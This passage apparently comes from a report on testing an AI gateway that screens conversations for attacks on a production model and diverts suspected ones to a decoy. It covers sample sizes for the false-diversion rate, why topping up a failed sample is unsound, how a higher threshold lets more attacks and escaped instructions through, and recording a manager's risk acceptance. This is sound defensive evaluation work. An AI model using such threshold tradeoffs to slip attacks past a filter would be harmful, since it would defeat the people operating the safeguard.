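In the next test, the gateway will score live conversations without diverting any. If the true rate is 0.35%, the company needs about 12,500 new legitimate conversations for an 80% chance of passing. Reviewers need to read only the conversations that the gateway would have diverted, since almost all the others are legitimate. The company will judge the new sample on its own, because adding conversations to the old sample until the result passes would give a bad gateway many chances to pass.

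If the gateway fails again, the company can raise the gateway's threshold so that it diverts fewer customers. That would let more attacks reach the production model, and the upper end of the interval for escaped instructions is already only half a percentage point below the limit, so the company would also have to repeat the test for escaped instructions.

If managers decide that the leak is too urgent to wait, they can deploy the decoy as an exception. The report should include the failed result and name the person who accepted the risk. The pass mark should stay at 0.5%.
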